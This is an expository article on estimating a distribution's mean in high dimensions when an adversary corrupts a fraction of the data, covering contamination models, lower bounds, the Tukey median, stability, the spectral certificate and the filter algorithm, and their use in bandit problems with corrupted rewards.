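# High-dimensional robust mean estimation and its use in sequential decision problems

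## What is robust mean estimation, and why does the ordinary average fail?

Robust mean estimation means estimating the mean of a probability distribution when some of the data are wrong. The errors may come from a faulty instrument, a mislabelled specimen or somebody who planted false records, and nobody knows in advance which records to distrust. The problem belongs to robust statistics, which dates from the 1960s, but until 2016 no practical method had a good guarantee for high-dimensional data, where each record is a long list of numbers. The same tools are now used in sequential decision problems, where an algorithm repeatedly picks an action and observes a noisy result, and has to rely on averages of results that somebody may have falsified.

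Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, calls mean estimation the prototypical question of statistical inference. Procedures such as linear regression and gradient descent use it as a component, so errors in the estimated mean cause errors in their results.

### The task

In the standard version of robust mean estimation, the data are n samples, each a list of d numbers. The inliers are drawn from a Gaussian distribution with unknown mean μ and identity covariance, so their d coordinates are independent and each has variance 1. The outliers are samples placed or altered by an adversary, who controls a fraction ε of the data. The samples are not labeled as inliers or outliers. The goal is to produce an estimate μ̂ that is close to μ in Euclidean distance.

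The adversary need not exist in practice. *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, the opening chapter of Diakonikolas and Kane's textbook on the subject, acknowledges that worst-case errors may be more pessimistic than necessary, but an algorithm that withstands the worst case also withstands every other corruption of the same size. The assumption about the inliers is harder to drop because, without one, there is no way to tell whether an extreme value is an error or a genuine but rare observation.

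With clean data, no estimator improves on the ordinary average by more than a constant factor. Each coordinate of the average is off by about 1/√n, so the average is a distance of about √(d/n) from the true mean. The running example uses d = 10,000, n = 4,000,000 and ε = 0.05, so the sampling error √(d/n) is 0.05 and the adversary controls 200,000 samples.

For Gaussians of this kind, the distance between two means determines how much the distributions overlap. If μ̂ is 0.05 from μ, the estimated and true distributions are nearly the same, and the probability of any event differs between them by at most about 0.02. If the distance is 5, they hardly overlap, and one could tell from a single draw which distribution it came from more than 99 times in 100. An error of 5 is therefore a failure, even though it is only 0.05 per coordinate when spread evenly over 10,000 coordinates.

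### What the adversary may do

Results in this field depend on what the adversary can do, and two models are most common. In Huber contamination, the samples are drawn independently from the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the true distribution and Q is arbitrary, so each sample comes from Q with probability ε. The adversary must choose Q before seeing any data and can only add bad points. In strong contamination, the adversary inspects all n clean samples and then replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points.

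Strong contamination is harder to withstand than Huber contamination, as the median shows in one dimension (d = 1). A Huber adversary does the most damage by putting every outlier far out on one side, say the right. With ε = 0.05, the median of the mixture is then at the 52.6th percentile of the inlier distribution, 0.066 above the true mean. Under strong contamination, the adversary can move 5 percent of all samples, all from the left half, to the far right. The median is then at the 55th percentile of the clean data, 0.126 above the mean. The error is almost twice as large, though still modest.

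Deleting samples does little damage on its own. If the adversary removes the largest 5 percent of the samples along some direction, the average of the rest moves by about 0.11 in that direction, whatever the dimension. Deletion is useful to the adversary because it helps hide planted points. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, point out that carefully removing good points can compensate for the biases that planted points introduce, so that the data look less suspicious than they should.

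In a third model, between these two in strength, the adversary replaces the true distribution with any distribution within total variation distance ε of it, without seeing the samples. (Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.) This adversary can remove probability mass as well as add it. An exercise in *Introduction to Robust Statistics* ranks the three models. Total variation contamination can reproduce Huber contamination at the same ε, and strong contamination can reproduce total variation contamination if the sample is large and the adversary may corrupt slightly more than an ε fraction of it. The fraction must be slightly larger because independent draws might contain a few more than εn bad points. In the running example, the number of bad points averages 200,000 with a standard deviation of about 440,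 so the increase can be very small. An algorithm that works under strong contamination therefore also works under the two weaker models, and most of the algorithms in the textbook work under strong contamination.

Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that an adversary who sees the sample has no real advantage over one who must commit beforehand, provided that the algorithm can collect polynomially more data. To convert an algorithm, they collect the larger sample, draw a random subsample of the original size, and run the original algorithm on that. Strong contamination and total variation contamination are equivalent in this sense, but the result doesn't cover Huber's model, where the adversary cannot delete data.

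The amount of extra data can also be large. The upper bound on the larger sample grows with the fourth power of n, so an algorithm that needs 1,000 samples might need a trillion, before counting the other factors in the bound. The bound may be loose, but some increase is unavoidable for certain tasks. For example, testing a hypothesis about a Gaussian's mean can take n samples when the adversary adds points without seeing the data, but roughly n^(4/3) when the adversary sees the data first. A guarantee that holds directly under strong contamination is therefore useful when the number of samples matters, as it does in the decision problems below.

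### Why simple methods fail

An adversary who controls a single sample can move the average arbitrarily far. Moving one of n samples a distance R moves the average by R/n, so even with four million samples, moving one point by 40 million shifts the estimate by 10. Maximum likelihood, the textbook method for fitting a model, has the same problem for a Gaussian with known covariance. As Diakonikolas and colleagues note, the likelihood is largest at the point that minimises the sum of squared distances to the data, which is the average.

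The obvious repair, discarding points that are too far out, works well in one dimension. It is harder in high dimensions because almost no sample from a Gaussian lies near the mean. The squared distance of an inlier from μ is a sum of d terms that each average 1, so the distance is close to √d. In the running example, nearly every inlier lies in a thin shell between 98 and 102 from the centre. Any cut-off has to be beyond that shell to avoid discarding the good data.

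So the adversary puts the outliers in the shell. *All-in-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (Dalalyan and Minasyan, 2020) considers a statistician who learns each point's distance from the true mean from an oracle, discards every point farther away than 2√d, and averages the rest. The adversary places all εn outliers at one point, at distance √d. None of them is discarded, and together they shift the average by ε√d. In the running example the shift is 0.05 × 100 = 5, although an error of order 0.05 plus the sampling error is possible. Knowing the distances doesn't prevent this, and a tighter cut-off wouldn't either, because the outliers are about as far from the true mean as ordinary points are. With the cut-off at 2√d, the adversary could have nearly doubled the shift by placing the outliers at a distance just under 200.

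These points are harmful because they pull the average in the same direction. If the adversary had scattered the same 200,000 outliers over the shell in random directions, their pulls would mostly cancel, and the average would move by about 0.01. Such outliers would be impossible to identify, but they would do too little harm to need removing. *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation*, the textbook's second chapter, uses this as the starting point for efficient algorithms, which only have to catch outliers that pull together. That shared pull is detectable in the variance.

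The median did well in one dimension, but it has no single definition in d dimensions. One version, the coordinatewise median, takes the median of each coordinate separately. If the outliers lie far out in the direction where all coordinates increase together, each coordinate's median moves by 0.066, as in the one-dimensional calculation. With 10,000 coordinates, the estimate is then off by a distance of √10,000 × 0.066 = 6.6, which is worse than the trimmed average's error with outliers in the shell.

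Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) show in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* that, under Huber contamination, the worst-case squared error of the coordinatewise median is of order d · max(1/n, ε²), while the best possible is of order max(d/n, ε²). The sampling term, d/n, is the same in both, but the coordinatewise median multiplies the corruption term, ε², by d. It therefore keeps the accuracy it would have on clean data only up to around √n outliers, while the best estimator tolerates around √(nd). In the running example, these limits are 2,000 and 200,000 outliers, up to constants.

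The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the data, and it is quick to compute. At that point the unit vectors towards all the samples sum to zero, so an outlier a million units away pulls no harder than one nearby. However, the inliers surround the centre at distance √d, so if the estimate drifts by s, their average pull back towards the centre is only about s/√d. A fraction ε of outliers in one direction pulls with total strength ε. The forces balance when s is about ε√d, which is a little over 5 in the running example. Lai, Rao and Vempala proved in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (2016) that an error of this order can occur.

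The problem may have gone unnoticed for so long partly because classical robust statistics often ranked estimators by breakdown point, the smallest fraction of outliers that can drive the error to infinity. By that measure the average scores zero and the coordinatewise median scores one half, the maximum. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* compares this ranking with the actual errors and shows that it is misleading. An estimator can have the maximum breakdown point and still be off by ε√d, which is finite but too large for the estimate to be useful in high dimensions.

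### From 1964 to 2016

Peter Huber laid the foundations in 1964 with *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, a study of contaminated normal distributions in one dimension. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, called it the founding paper of a stability theory for statistical procedures. John Tukey supplied the key idea for higher dimensions a decade later. Later authors trace it to *Mathematics and the Picturing of Data*, his paper for the 1974 International Congress of Mathematicians, which most of them date to 1975. A point's depth is the smallest share of the data on one side of any hyperplane through it, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. Unlike the coordinatewise median, it takes every direction into account, and its error has no factor of √d in the corruption term. But computing it is NP-hard, so an efficient general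 method almost certainly doesn't exist. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, describe an equally accurate alternative that uses a finite set of directions, but the number of directions grows exponentially with d.

For decades, no known estimator was both accurate and practical to compute in high dimensions. Huber wrote of estimators with high breakdown points, "We might say they break down by failing to give a timely answer!" In 1997 he complained that none of the recent proposals could handle a regression with 2,000 rows and 50 columns. In 2015 Chen and colleagues proposed a depth-based method for covariance matrices, related to Tukey's method. They recommended it for practical use in up to about ten dimensions.

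Two groups independently overcame this obstacle in 2016. Diakonikolas and colleagues gave the first polynomial-time estimator whose corruption error doesn't depend on the dimension. Its error is of order ε√log(1/ε). Lai and colleagues obtained ε√log d, which grows extremely slowly with the dimension, and their guarantees covered a wider range of distributions. Constants aside, these errors are about 0.09 and 0.15 in the running example, so the difference between them matters far less than the difference between either one and 5. Lai and colleagues built on earlier work by Brubaker on clustering noisy data, and Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledge a parallel with a 2009 method for learning classifiers from corrupted examples. Lai and colleagues also reported that their code took a couple of seconds on a laptop for 5,000 samples in 500 dimensions. This is well beyond the size Huber had despaired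 of, although he was discussing regression rather than mean estimation.

### Bandits, regret and confidence widths

So far we have assumed that the data are already collected. In a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, an algorithm has to collect the data itself. In each of T rounds, it chooses one of several actions, called arms, and receives a noisy reward from that arm. It doesn't see what the other arms would have given, and it gives up expected reward whenever it chooses an arm that is worse than the best one. A website choosing which headline to show each visitor faces this kind of problem.

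Performance is usually measured by regret, the total expected reward lost by not playing the best arm from the start. If the best arm has an average reward of 0.5 and another has 0.4, each round on the worse arm adds 0.1 to the regret. Some regret is unavoidable because the algorithm can only learn about an arm's reward by playing it. Playing an arm to gain information is called exploration. An algorithm that explores too little may settle on the wrong arm, while one that explores too much wastes rounds on arms it could already have ruled out.

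With thousands of arms, trying each one separately is hopeless, so many bandit models assume linear rewards. Each arm has a known description x, a vector of d numbers, and its expected reward is the inner product ⟨x, θ⟩ with an unknown vector θ that all arms share. Writing x_t for the arm played in round t and x* for the best arm, the regret is

R_T = Σ_{t=1}^{T} ( ⟨x*, θ⟩ − ⟨x_t, θ⟩ ).

Every reward now gives information about θ, and so about every arm. Predicting an arm's reward requires an estimate of θ, which is a high-dimensional estimation problem. If an arm's description has length 1, its predicted reward can be off by as much as the Euclidean distance between θ and the estimate, but no more. A distance of 5 therefore allows errors of up to 5, while a distance of 0.05 limits them to 0.05.

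A bandit algorithm decides when an arm has had enough trials by attaching a confidence width to each estimated reward. This width is a margin of error that fails with only a small probability δ. For the average of m uncorrupted rewards with Gaussian noise of variance 1, a valid width is √(2 ln(2/δ)/m). With 1,000 plays and δ = 0.01, this is about 0.10. An elimination algorithm drops an arm once the top of its confidence interval falls below the bottom of another arm's.

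Now suppose an adversary replaces 50 of the 1,000 rewards from the better arm, which pays 0.5, with the value −10. The arm's average drops to about −0.03, and its confidence interval reaches no higher than 0.08. The interval for the arm that pays 0.4 starts near 0.30, so the algorithm drops the better arm, which adds 100,000 to its regret over the next million rounds. If the algorithm uses medians instead of averages, the same 50 rewards can lower the estimate by at most about 0.13, apart from sampling noise. If the confidence width also allows for that shift, the intervals overlap and the algorithm keeps the better arm.

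An algorithm that gathers its own data uses each estimate to decide what to observe next. If it drops an arm by mistake, it collects no more rewards from that arm that could reveal the mistake. It therefore needs both a good estimate and a bound on the estimate's error to determine when dropping an arm is safe. That bound must hold with known probability and account for both corruption and noise.

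## How accurately can anyone estimate the mean under attack?

A confidence width is valid only if it covers the error that an adversary can force. For Gaussian data with identity covariance, the smallest error any estimator can guarantee is of order

√(d/n) + ε.

Statisticians call this the minimax rate, meaning the error of the best estimator against the worst combination of true mean and corruption, up to constant factors. Chen and colleagues proved that under Huber contamination no estimator has a better rate, even with unlimited computing time, and that the Tukey median achieves this one.

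The first term, the sampling error, shrinks as n grows, but the corruption term ε stays the same. In the running example both are 0.05. With a hundred times as much data, 400 million samples, the sampling error falls to 0.005 while the corruption term remains 0.05. Beyond about d/ε² samples, which is 4 million here, more data helps very little unless the new data are cleaner.

The dimension d is the right measure only when the data vary equally in all directions. For a general covariance matrix, Dalalyan and Minasyan replace it with the effective rank, which is the sum of the variances along the principal directions divided by the largest of them. If 100 of the 10,000 coordinates have variance 1 and the others have variance 0.01, the effective rank is 199, and the sampling term drops from 0.05 to 0.007. The corruption term does not change, because the adversary needs only one direction with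 variance 1 to cause that much error.

### Two means, one set of data

The ε term comes from a short argument in one dimension. Let p₁ and p₂ be the densities of two Gaussians with variance 1, and choose their means so that the total variation distance between them is exactly ε/(1−ε). Suppose the inliers come from p₁. A Huber adversary then places outliers only where p₂ is larger than p₁, with density

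q₁ = ((1−ε)/ε) · max(p₂ − p₁, 0).

The area under max(p₂ − p₁, 0) is the total variation distance, so q₁ has total area 1, as a density must. The data that the statistician sees have density

(1−ε)p₁ + εq₁ = (1−ε)(p₁ + max(p₂ − p₁, 0)) = (1−ε) max(p₁, p₂).

If the inliers come from p₂ instead, the adversary fills in the region where p₁ is larger. The observed density is again (1−ε) max(p₁, p₂). Because the data have the same distribution in both cases, no estimator can distinguish them, even with infinitely many samples.

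For ε = 0.1, the required distance is 1/9. Two Gaussians whose means differ by Δ are at total variation distance 2Φ(Δ/2) − 1, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below x. Setting this equal to 1/9 gives Δ ≈ 0.28, so any estimate is at least 0.14 away from one of the two means. Since the estimator's output has the same distribution in both situations, its error in at least one of them is at least 0.14 with probability at least one half.

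The outliers in this construction look ordinary. If we place zero at the midpoint between the two means, about 99 percent of the outliers lie between 0 and 3, where there are also many inliers.

With unlimited data in one dimension, the median reaches this limit exactly. At ε = 0.05 the limit is 0.066, the same shift that a Huber adversary caused in the median earlier. For small ε the limit is about 1.25ε.

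An adversary who can delete data as well as add it does more damage. If two Gaussians are at total variation distance 2ε, the adversary can turn either one into the equal mixture of both by changing an ε share of its probability, which makes the two indistinguishable. At ε = 0.1, the unavoidable error is 0.25, compared with 0.14 when the adversary can only add data.

In d dimensions the adversary can use the same construction along any single axis, so the error is still at least of order ε. (Applied over T rounds, the argument also gives a lower bound on the regret of bandit algorithms.) Even 10,000 axes give the adversary no further advantage, which is less obvious because the errors of the coordinatewise and geometric medians both grow by a factor of √d.

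### Why the Tukey median reaches the limit

In a clean Gaussian, the true mean has depth 1/2 because every hyperplane through it leaves half of the probability on each side. A point at distance s from the mean has depth 1 − Φ(s), since the hyperplane through the point that cuts off the least probability is perpendicular to the line from the point to the mean.

Now let an ε share of the data be outliers, and assume for the moment that n is unlimited. The inliers alone still give the true mean a depth of at least (1−ε)/2. The Tukey median is the deepest point, so its depth is at least as great. Outliers can supply at most ε of that. Dividing the remainder by 1−ε, the share of inliers, shows that the depth of the Tukey median among the inliers is at least

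((1−ε)/2 − ε)/(1−ε) = 1/2 − ε/(1−ε).

If the Tukey median is at distance s from the true mean, then 1 − Φ(s) ≥ 1/2 − ε/(1−ε). For ε = 0.1 this gives s ≤ 0.28, twice the lower bound of 0.14. The bound does not depend on the dimension, because the definition of depth covers every direction, including the direction of the estimate's error.

With finite data, the share of the sample in a half-space differs from its true probability. The largest difference over all half-spaces is of order √(d/n), which gives the sampling term. Chen and colleagues prove the full theorem for ε below 1/5 and note that the proof extends to any fixed level below 1/3.

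The bound above becomes infinite at ε = 1/3, where the Tukey median can actually fail. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *When does the Tukey Median work?*, confirm that its breakdown point under Huber contamination is 1/3 for symmetric distributions in two or more dimensions. They also show that this falls to 1/4 in three or more dimensions if the adversary can move probability mass instead of only adding it. Their example puts a quarter of the mass at each corner of a flat square in three-dimensional space. The adversary lifts one corner far above the others, so that the four points form a tetrahedron. Every point inside the tetrahedron has depth 1/4, and no point has more, so a deepest point can be arbitrarily far from the centre. Their alternative estimator fits the symmetric distribution whose half-space probabilities best match the data. It breaks down only at 1/2, the highest breakdown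 point possible for any estimator that shifts with the data.

Minsker and Shen (2024), in *Improved performance guarantees for Tukey's median*, proved that on clean Gaussian data the sampling error of the Tukey median depends on the effective rank instead of d. They extended this to contaminated data when ε is at least of order √(d/n), but left part of the range below that open. They also point out that when there are more dimensions than samples, every point in the convex hull of the data has the same depth. The Tukey median, which they define as the centre of the deepest region, is then the average of the data and gives no protection against contamination.

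The main obstacle is still that the Tukey median is NP-hard to compute. Chen and colleagues cite a running time of order n^(d−1) to compute it exactly from n samples in d dimensions. For 1,000 samples in ten dimensions, that is 10²⁷ steps, or about 30 years on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second.

Under strong contamination, the best efficient algorithms, described in the next section, lose only a factor of √log(1/ε), which is about 1.7 at ε = 0.05. Dalalyan and Minasyan note that no polynomial-time statistical query algorithm can remove this factor. Such algorithms use only approximate averages of functions of the data, so the result is strong evidence of a computational barrier but doesn't rule out other kinds of efficient algorithms.

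### Less knowledge about the clean data costs accuracy

Everything so far relied on knowing that the inliers are Gaussian. Without any assumption about the inliers, estimating the mean can be impossible, as an example from Diakonikolas and Kane shows. Suppose that only one value in a distribution can repeat, and that this value equals the mean and appears with probability ε. With clean data, we can find the mean by waiting until a value appears twice. But an adversary who can alter an ε fraction of the samples can change every copy of that value, leaving no information about the mean.

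Between these extremes, the error from corruption depends on how far the clean distribution's rare values can lie from its mean. Suppose we know only that the variance is at most 1, and the data are 99 percent zeros and 1 percent tens. The tens may be genuine, since a distribution that yields 10 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise has variance 0.99. Its mean is 0.1. Alternatively, an adversary with ε = 0.01 may have planted the tens, in which case the true mean is 0. The data are the same either way, so any estimate is off by at least 0.05, or five times the corruption fraction, in at least one of the two cases.

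The same trade-off works for any ε. A distribution with variance of about 1 can put probability ε at distance 1/√ε, which shifts its mean by ε × 1/√ε = √ε. If instead the p-th moment (the average p-th power of the distance from the mean, along any direction) is bounded, the rare values can be no farther out than about ε^(−1/p), and the shift is ε^(1−1/p). Sub-Gaussian distributions, whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, allow a distance of about √log(1/ε) and so a shift of ε√log(1/ε). For a true Gaussian the error is smaller still, because its exact shape is known and the adversary cannot pass off extra values in the tail as genuine.

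| What we know about the clean data | Corruption term | At ε = 0.05 | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, known covariance | ε | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Sub-Gaussian | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Four bounded moments | ε^(3/4) | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Bounded covariance only | √ε | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The numbers leave out constant factors. The ratio between the first and last rows grows as the data get cleaner, from about 4 at ε = 0.05 to 10 at ε = 0.01. When only the covariance is bounded, halving the corruption term requires cutting the corruption fraction to a quarter of its value.

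The exponential-time method that Diakonikolas and Kane describe as an alternative to the Tukey median attains all of these errors. In each direction, it uses the median if the data are Gaussian and otherwise the trimmed mean, which discards or clips the extreme values before averaging.

Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, cover the cases with a single formula for strong contamination. Its corruption term is the smallest value of ν_p · ε^(1−1/p) over all p, where ν_p is the p-th root of the largest p-th moment in any direction. For sub-Gaussian data, ν_p grows like √p, and choosing p near log(1/ε) recovers ε√log(1/ε). Their efficient algorithms reach this rate without needing p or ν_p as input, if the covariance matrix is known or is a multiple of the identity.

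If the covariance is unknown and arbitrary, however, the error guarantee of these algorithms gains a term of order √ε, the same order as when the only assumption is that the covariance is bounded. Statistical query lower bounds suggest that an efficient algorithm can avoid this term only if the number of samples grows at least as fast as d². In the running example, d² is 100 million, but only 4 million samples are available. In practice, knowing the covariance can therefore matter as much as knowing that the tails are light.

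### Adversaries with less freedom

The indistinguishability argument works only if the adversary can choose the exact distribution of the outliers. The density q₁ is zero on one side of the midpoint, and the resulting mixture has a sharp corner there. If the adversary is restricted from using such shapes, the ε term may disappear.

One restriction of this kind is mean-shift contamination, in which each outlier comes from the same distribution as the inliers but with a different centre chosen by the adversary. An example is a balance with known measurement noise that usually weighs the right specimen but sometimes the wrong one. The model grew out of large-scale hypothesis testing, in which most test statistics share one centre and the rest are shifted.

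Every observation is now a centre plus noise from the same known distribution, so the observed distribution is a blurred version of the distribution of centres. Blurring multiplies the Fourier transform of the centres by that of the noise. Dividing by the noise's transform therefore recovers the distribution of centres, in which the true mean is a spike of weight at least 1−ε. If ε is less than one half, one can locate that spike to any accuracy with enough data. Kotekal and Gao (2024), in *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference*, used such Fourier estimators to establish the best possible rates for Gaussian noise in one dimension.

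But high accuracy requires a very large number of samples. For Gaussian noise, *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) gives the number needed to reach error η as about d times e raised to a multiple of (ε/η)². Halving η quadruples the exponent, so an exponential factor of e⁵, or about 150, becomes e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. The error can therefore go below ε, but in practice probably not far below.

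Some other noise distributions require far fewer samples. For Laplace noise, whose density has a sharp peak, the number needed is of order dε²/η⁴, so halving η multiplies it by only 16. For noise uniform on an interval, it is of order 1/η in one dimension, since the ends of the interval mark its position precisely. But some distributions, such as the one with density proportional to (sin(πx)/πx)², are so smooth that their Fourier transform is zero beyond some frequency. These erase the fine detail completely, so the error again has a floor proportional to ε.

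The one-dimensional estimators extend to d dimensions by searching over exponentially many directions, which is hopeless when d is large. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination*, gave the first efficient algorithm for Gaussian noise. It works by discarding directions that don't matter:

1. Find a rough estimate of the mean with an ordinary robust method, and shift the data so that this estimate is at the origin. The true mean is now a short vector, and the task is to find it.
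2. Compute a matrix of second moments in which distant points get exponentially small weight, and subtract what pure noise would contribute. Outliers can add to this matrix in any direction but cannot cancel the contribution of the inliers.
3. Drop every direction in which the matrix is small. The true mean can have hardly any component there, or the inliers would have made the matrix larger.
4. Repeat with fresh samples until only about 1/η² dimensions remain, and search those exhaustively.

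The down-weighting in the second step keeps far-off outliers from making too many directions look important. The algorithm tolerates up to 49 percent outliers, does not need the actual fraction as an input, and runs in time polynomial in the number of samples. The number of samples it needs is exponential in 1/η², which is close to the best possible. *Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms* (2026) extends high-dimensional estimation to more general noise distributions. Its method treats the true mean as a single pure frequency in the transformed data and the contamination as added noise.

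Under realizable contamination, the adversary can only make samples go missing, each with a probability of at most ε that may depend on the sample's value. Data often go missing in this way. For instance, people with depression are more likely to hand in incomplete questionnaires. The mean can again be estimated to any accuracy, even when ε is above one half.

If two candidate Gaussians have means η apart, their densities at distance x from the midpoint differ by a factor of e^(ηx). Deletion can reduce a density to no less than 1−ε times its original value. The adversary can therefore make the candidates look the same near the centre, but not beyond a distance of log(1/(1−ε))/η, so the statistician has to look for the difference in the tails. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the difference shows only beyond 2.1 standard deviations, where one sample in 28 lies. With η = 0.02 it shows only beyond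 5.3, where one sample in seven million lies, and with η = 0.01 only about one sample in 10²⁵ is far enough out. By contrast, a Huber adversary with the same ε can hold the error at 0.14 however large the sample.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas (2026), in *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination*, studied how many samples and how much computation this takes in high dimensions. Write k for (log(1/(1−ε))/η)², the square of the distance just described. Earlier work had shown that about d/(η²(1−ε)) samples, plus a number exponential in k, are enough if the algorithm may search exponentially many directions. The 2026 paper proves that a statistical query algorithm must either make exponentially many queries or use roughly d^k samples, up to constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent. If the exponent were 4 and d were 10,000, e⁴ would be about 55, while d⁴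 would be 10¹⁶.

The same paper gives an algorithm that nearly matches this lower bound. It compares higher moments of the data instead of tail probabilities, since two Gaussians with means η apart must differ noticeably in one of their first k or so moments. Its running time is polynomial in n and d, times a factor that depends only on ε and η but is doubly exponential in k. The best accuracy an efficient algorithm can reach here seems to be far worse than the data permit, unlike in the mean-shift model with Gaussian noise.

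### When most of the data are false

If an unrestricted adversary controls more than half of the data, no method can reliably return one good estimate. Suppose a third of the samples are inliers. The adversary can place two more clusters of the same size and shape a million units away in different directions. Any of the three clusters could then be the real one, and the data give no way to tell which. An estimator that picks one will therefore be wrong with probability at least 2/3 in at least one of these three cases.

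An algorithm can still return a short list of candidates, at least one of which is close to the true mean, which is called list-decodable estimation. The list needs at least three entries in this example, and at least five if only a fifth of the samples are inliers. The other entries may be arbitrarily far off, so identifying the close one takes information from outside the data.

The missing-data model is an exception. When more than half the samples may be missing, Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas use a list-decodable estimator to produce candidates for a first rough estimate, then choose one by running a tournament that compares them against the data. The winner is about as accurate as the best candidate. A tournament can work in this model because the adversary can remove samples from the real cluster but cannot create a false one.

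## How does an efficient algorithm find outliers that look harmless one by one?

A harmful outlier can look ordinary. Suppose the adversary in the running example picks a direction v and places each of the 200,000 outliers exactly 10 units from the true mean along v, with the usual random noise in every other direction. Each outlier is then about √(10,000 + 100) ≈ 100.5 from the centre, well inside the shell where nearly all the inliers lie. It is ten standard deviations out along v, but the statistician doesn't know v, and every inlier is also extreme in some direction, since it lies about 100 standard deviations from the true mean along the line joining the two.

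As a group, the outliers are easy to detect. They move the mean by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 along v, and they also raise the variance there. The variance of a mixture of two groups is the average variance within the groups plus a term for the gap between their means. Along v the inliers have variance 1, the outliers have variance 0 and the gap is 10, so the total is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 5.7.

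In a clean Gaussian sample, the largest variance in any direction is about (1 + √(d/n))², which is 1.10 in the running example, so a variance of 5.7 is easy to notice.

Outliers that shift the mean in some direction also raise the variance in that direction. If an ε fraction of outliers moves the mean by s, they must lie s/ε from the true mean on average in that direction, which contributes at least s²/ε to the average squared distance from the true mean. The outliers in the shell that moved the average by 5 raise the variance to about 476. Outliers that move it by only 0.1 raise the variance to 1.14, which is hard to tell from sampling noise, but an error of 0.1 is small.

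The covariance matrix gives the variance in every direction. Its top eigenvector, the one with the largest eigenvalue, points in the direction of greatest variance, and standard software finds it quickly even when d is 10,000. An algorithm therefore does not need to search exponentially many directions, which the earlier accurate estimators had to do.

Outliers can raise the variance without shifting the mean. If half of them sit at +10 and half at −10 along v, the variance in that direction rises to 5.95 but the mean does not change. An algorithm that removes these points does some unnecessary work but does not harm the estimate.

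### Stability

The argument so far assumed that the inliers have variance 1 along v. An adversary who deletes inliers can change that, so a proof needs a guarantee about whatever inliers are left. Diakonikolas and Kane use a condition called stability, and some version of it appears in every known analysis of this kind. A set S of clean samples is (ε, r)-stable if, for every direction v (a vector of length 1) and every subset S′ that keeps at least a 1 − ε share of S,

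- the average of ⟨v, x − μ⟩ over S′ is at most r in absolute value, and
- the average of ⟨v, x − μ⟩² over S′ differs from 1 by at most r²/ε.

For a Gaussian with unlimited data and ε = 0.05, r = 0.11 is enough. Deleting the largest 5 percent of points along v moves the mean by 0.11. Deleting the 5 percent farthest from the centre in either direction lowers the variance from 1 to 0.76, and this change of 0.24 equals r²/ε = 0.11²/0.05.

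Under this definition, only the draw of the clean sample is random. Once that sample is stable, the rest of the argument holds for every possible corruption, including one that the adversary designs after studying the data. For sub-Gaussian data with identity covariance, a sample of order d/ε² is stable with high probability, with r of order ε√log(1/ε). If the covariance is only bounded, about d/ε samples give r of order √ε. No estimator can avoid these corruption terms for those classes of data. The proof first fixes one direction, where the worst deletion removes the tail, and then extends the result to all directions through a fine grid of them.

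### The spectral certificate

Now suppose that the adversary corrupts an ε fraction of a stable sample, and that the covariance matrix of the result has no eigenvalue above 1 + λ. The spectral certificate says that the ordinary average of the corrupted sample is then within a constant times

r + √(ελ)

of the true mean. The statistician can check the condition without knowing which points are outliers.

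The proof uses the same decomposition as the example. Let D be the distance between the mean of the surviving inliers and the mean of the outliers. The total variance along the line joining these means is at most 1 + λ. By stability, the inliers alone have variance of at least about 1 − r²/ε along this line, and the outliers' own variance cannot be negative. The gap term, ε(1 − ε)D², is therefore at most of order λ + r²/ε. So εD, which is how far the outliers pull the average away from the inliers' mean, is at most of order √(ελ) + r. The inliers' mean is within r of μ by the first stability condition, and adding the two distances gives the bound.

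With ε = 0.05, r = 0.11 and no excess variance, the error is at most about 0.23, whatever the adversary did.

The certificate also covers weighted averages, provided that no point gets more than 1/((1 − ε)n) of the total weight. This cap stops an algorithm from putting all the weight on a few points. Robust mean estimation then becomes a search for capped weights under which no direction has much excess variance. Such weights exist because equal weights on the surviving inliers meet both requirements.

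One of the first polynomial-time algorithms used convex programming to search for suitable weights on the samples. Whenever the current weights gave too much variance in some direction, the algorithm used that direction to rule out part of the space of weights. The method needs only stability, but it relies on the ellipsoid algorithm, which is slow in practice.

Lai, Rao and Vempala used the same link between mean and variance differently. After their algorithm discards the extreme points, the total variance over all directions is close to d, so the half of the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues cannot have much excess variance. The average is already a good estimate in those directions, so the algorithm keeps it there, projects the data onto the other half, and repeats. With 10,000 dimensions this takes about 13 halvings, and the errors of the stages add up to the factor √log d in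 their result.

### The filter

The filter is the method that most practitioners use. It works as follows:

1. Discard any points that lie absurdly far from the rest.
2. Compute the mean and covariance of the remaining points, and find the top eigenvalue and its eigenvector v.
3. If the eigenvalue is below a threshold slightly above 1, return the mean.
4. Otherwise, give each point a score equal to its squared distance from the mean along v. Remove or down-weight points with high scores, and go back to step 2.

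In the opening example the mean has moved to 0.5, so each outlier is 9.5 away from it and scores about 90. The outliers are 5 percent of the points but account for 79 percent of the variance. A filter that removes every point more than 5 from the mean along v would take out all 200,000 outliers and about 13 of the 3.8 million inliers.

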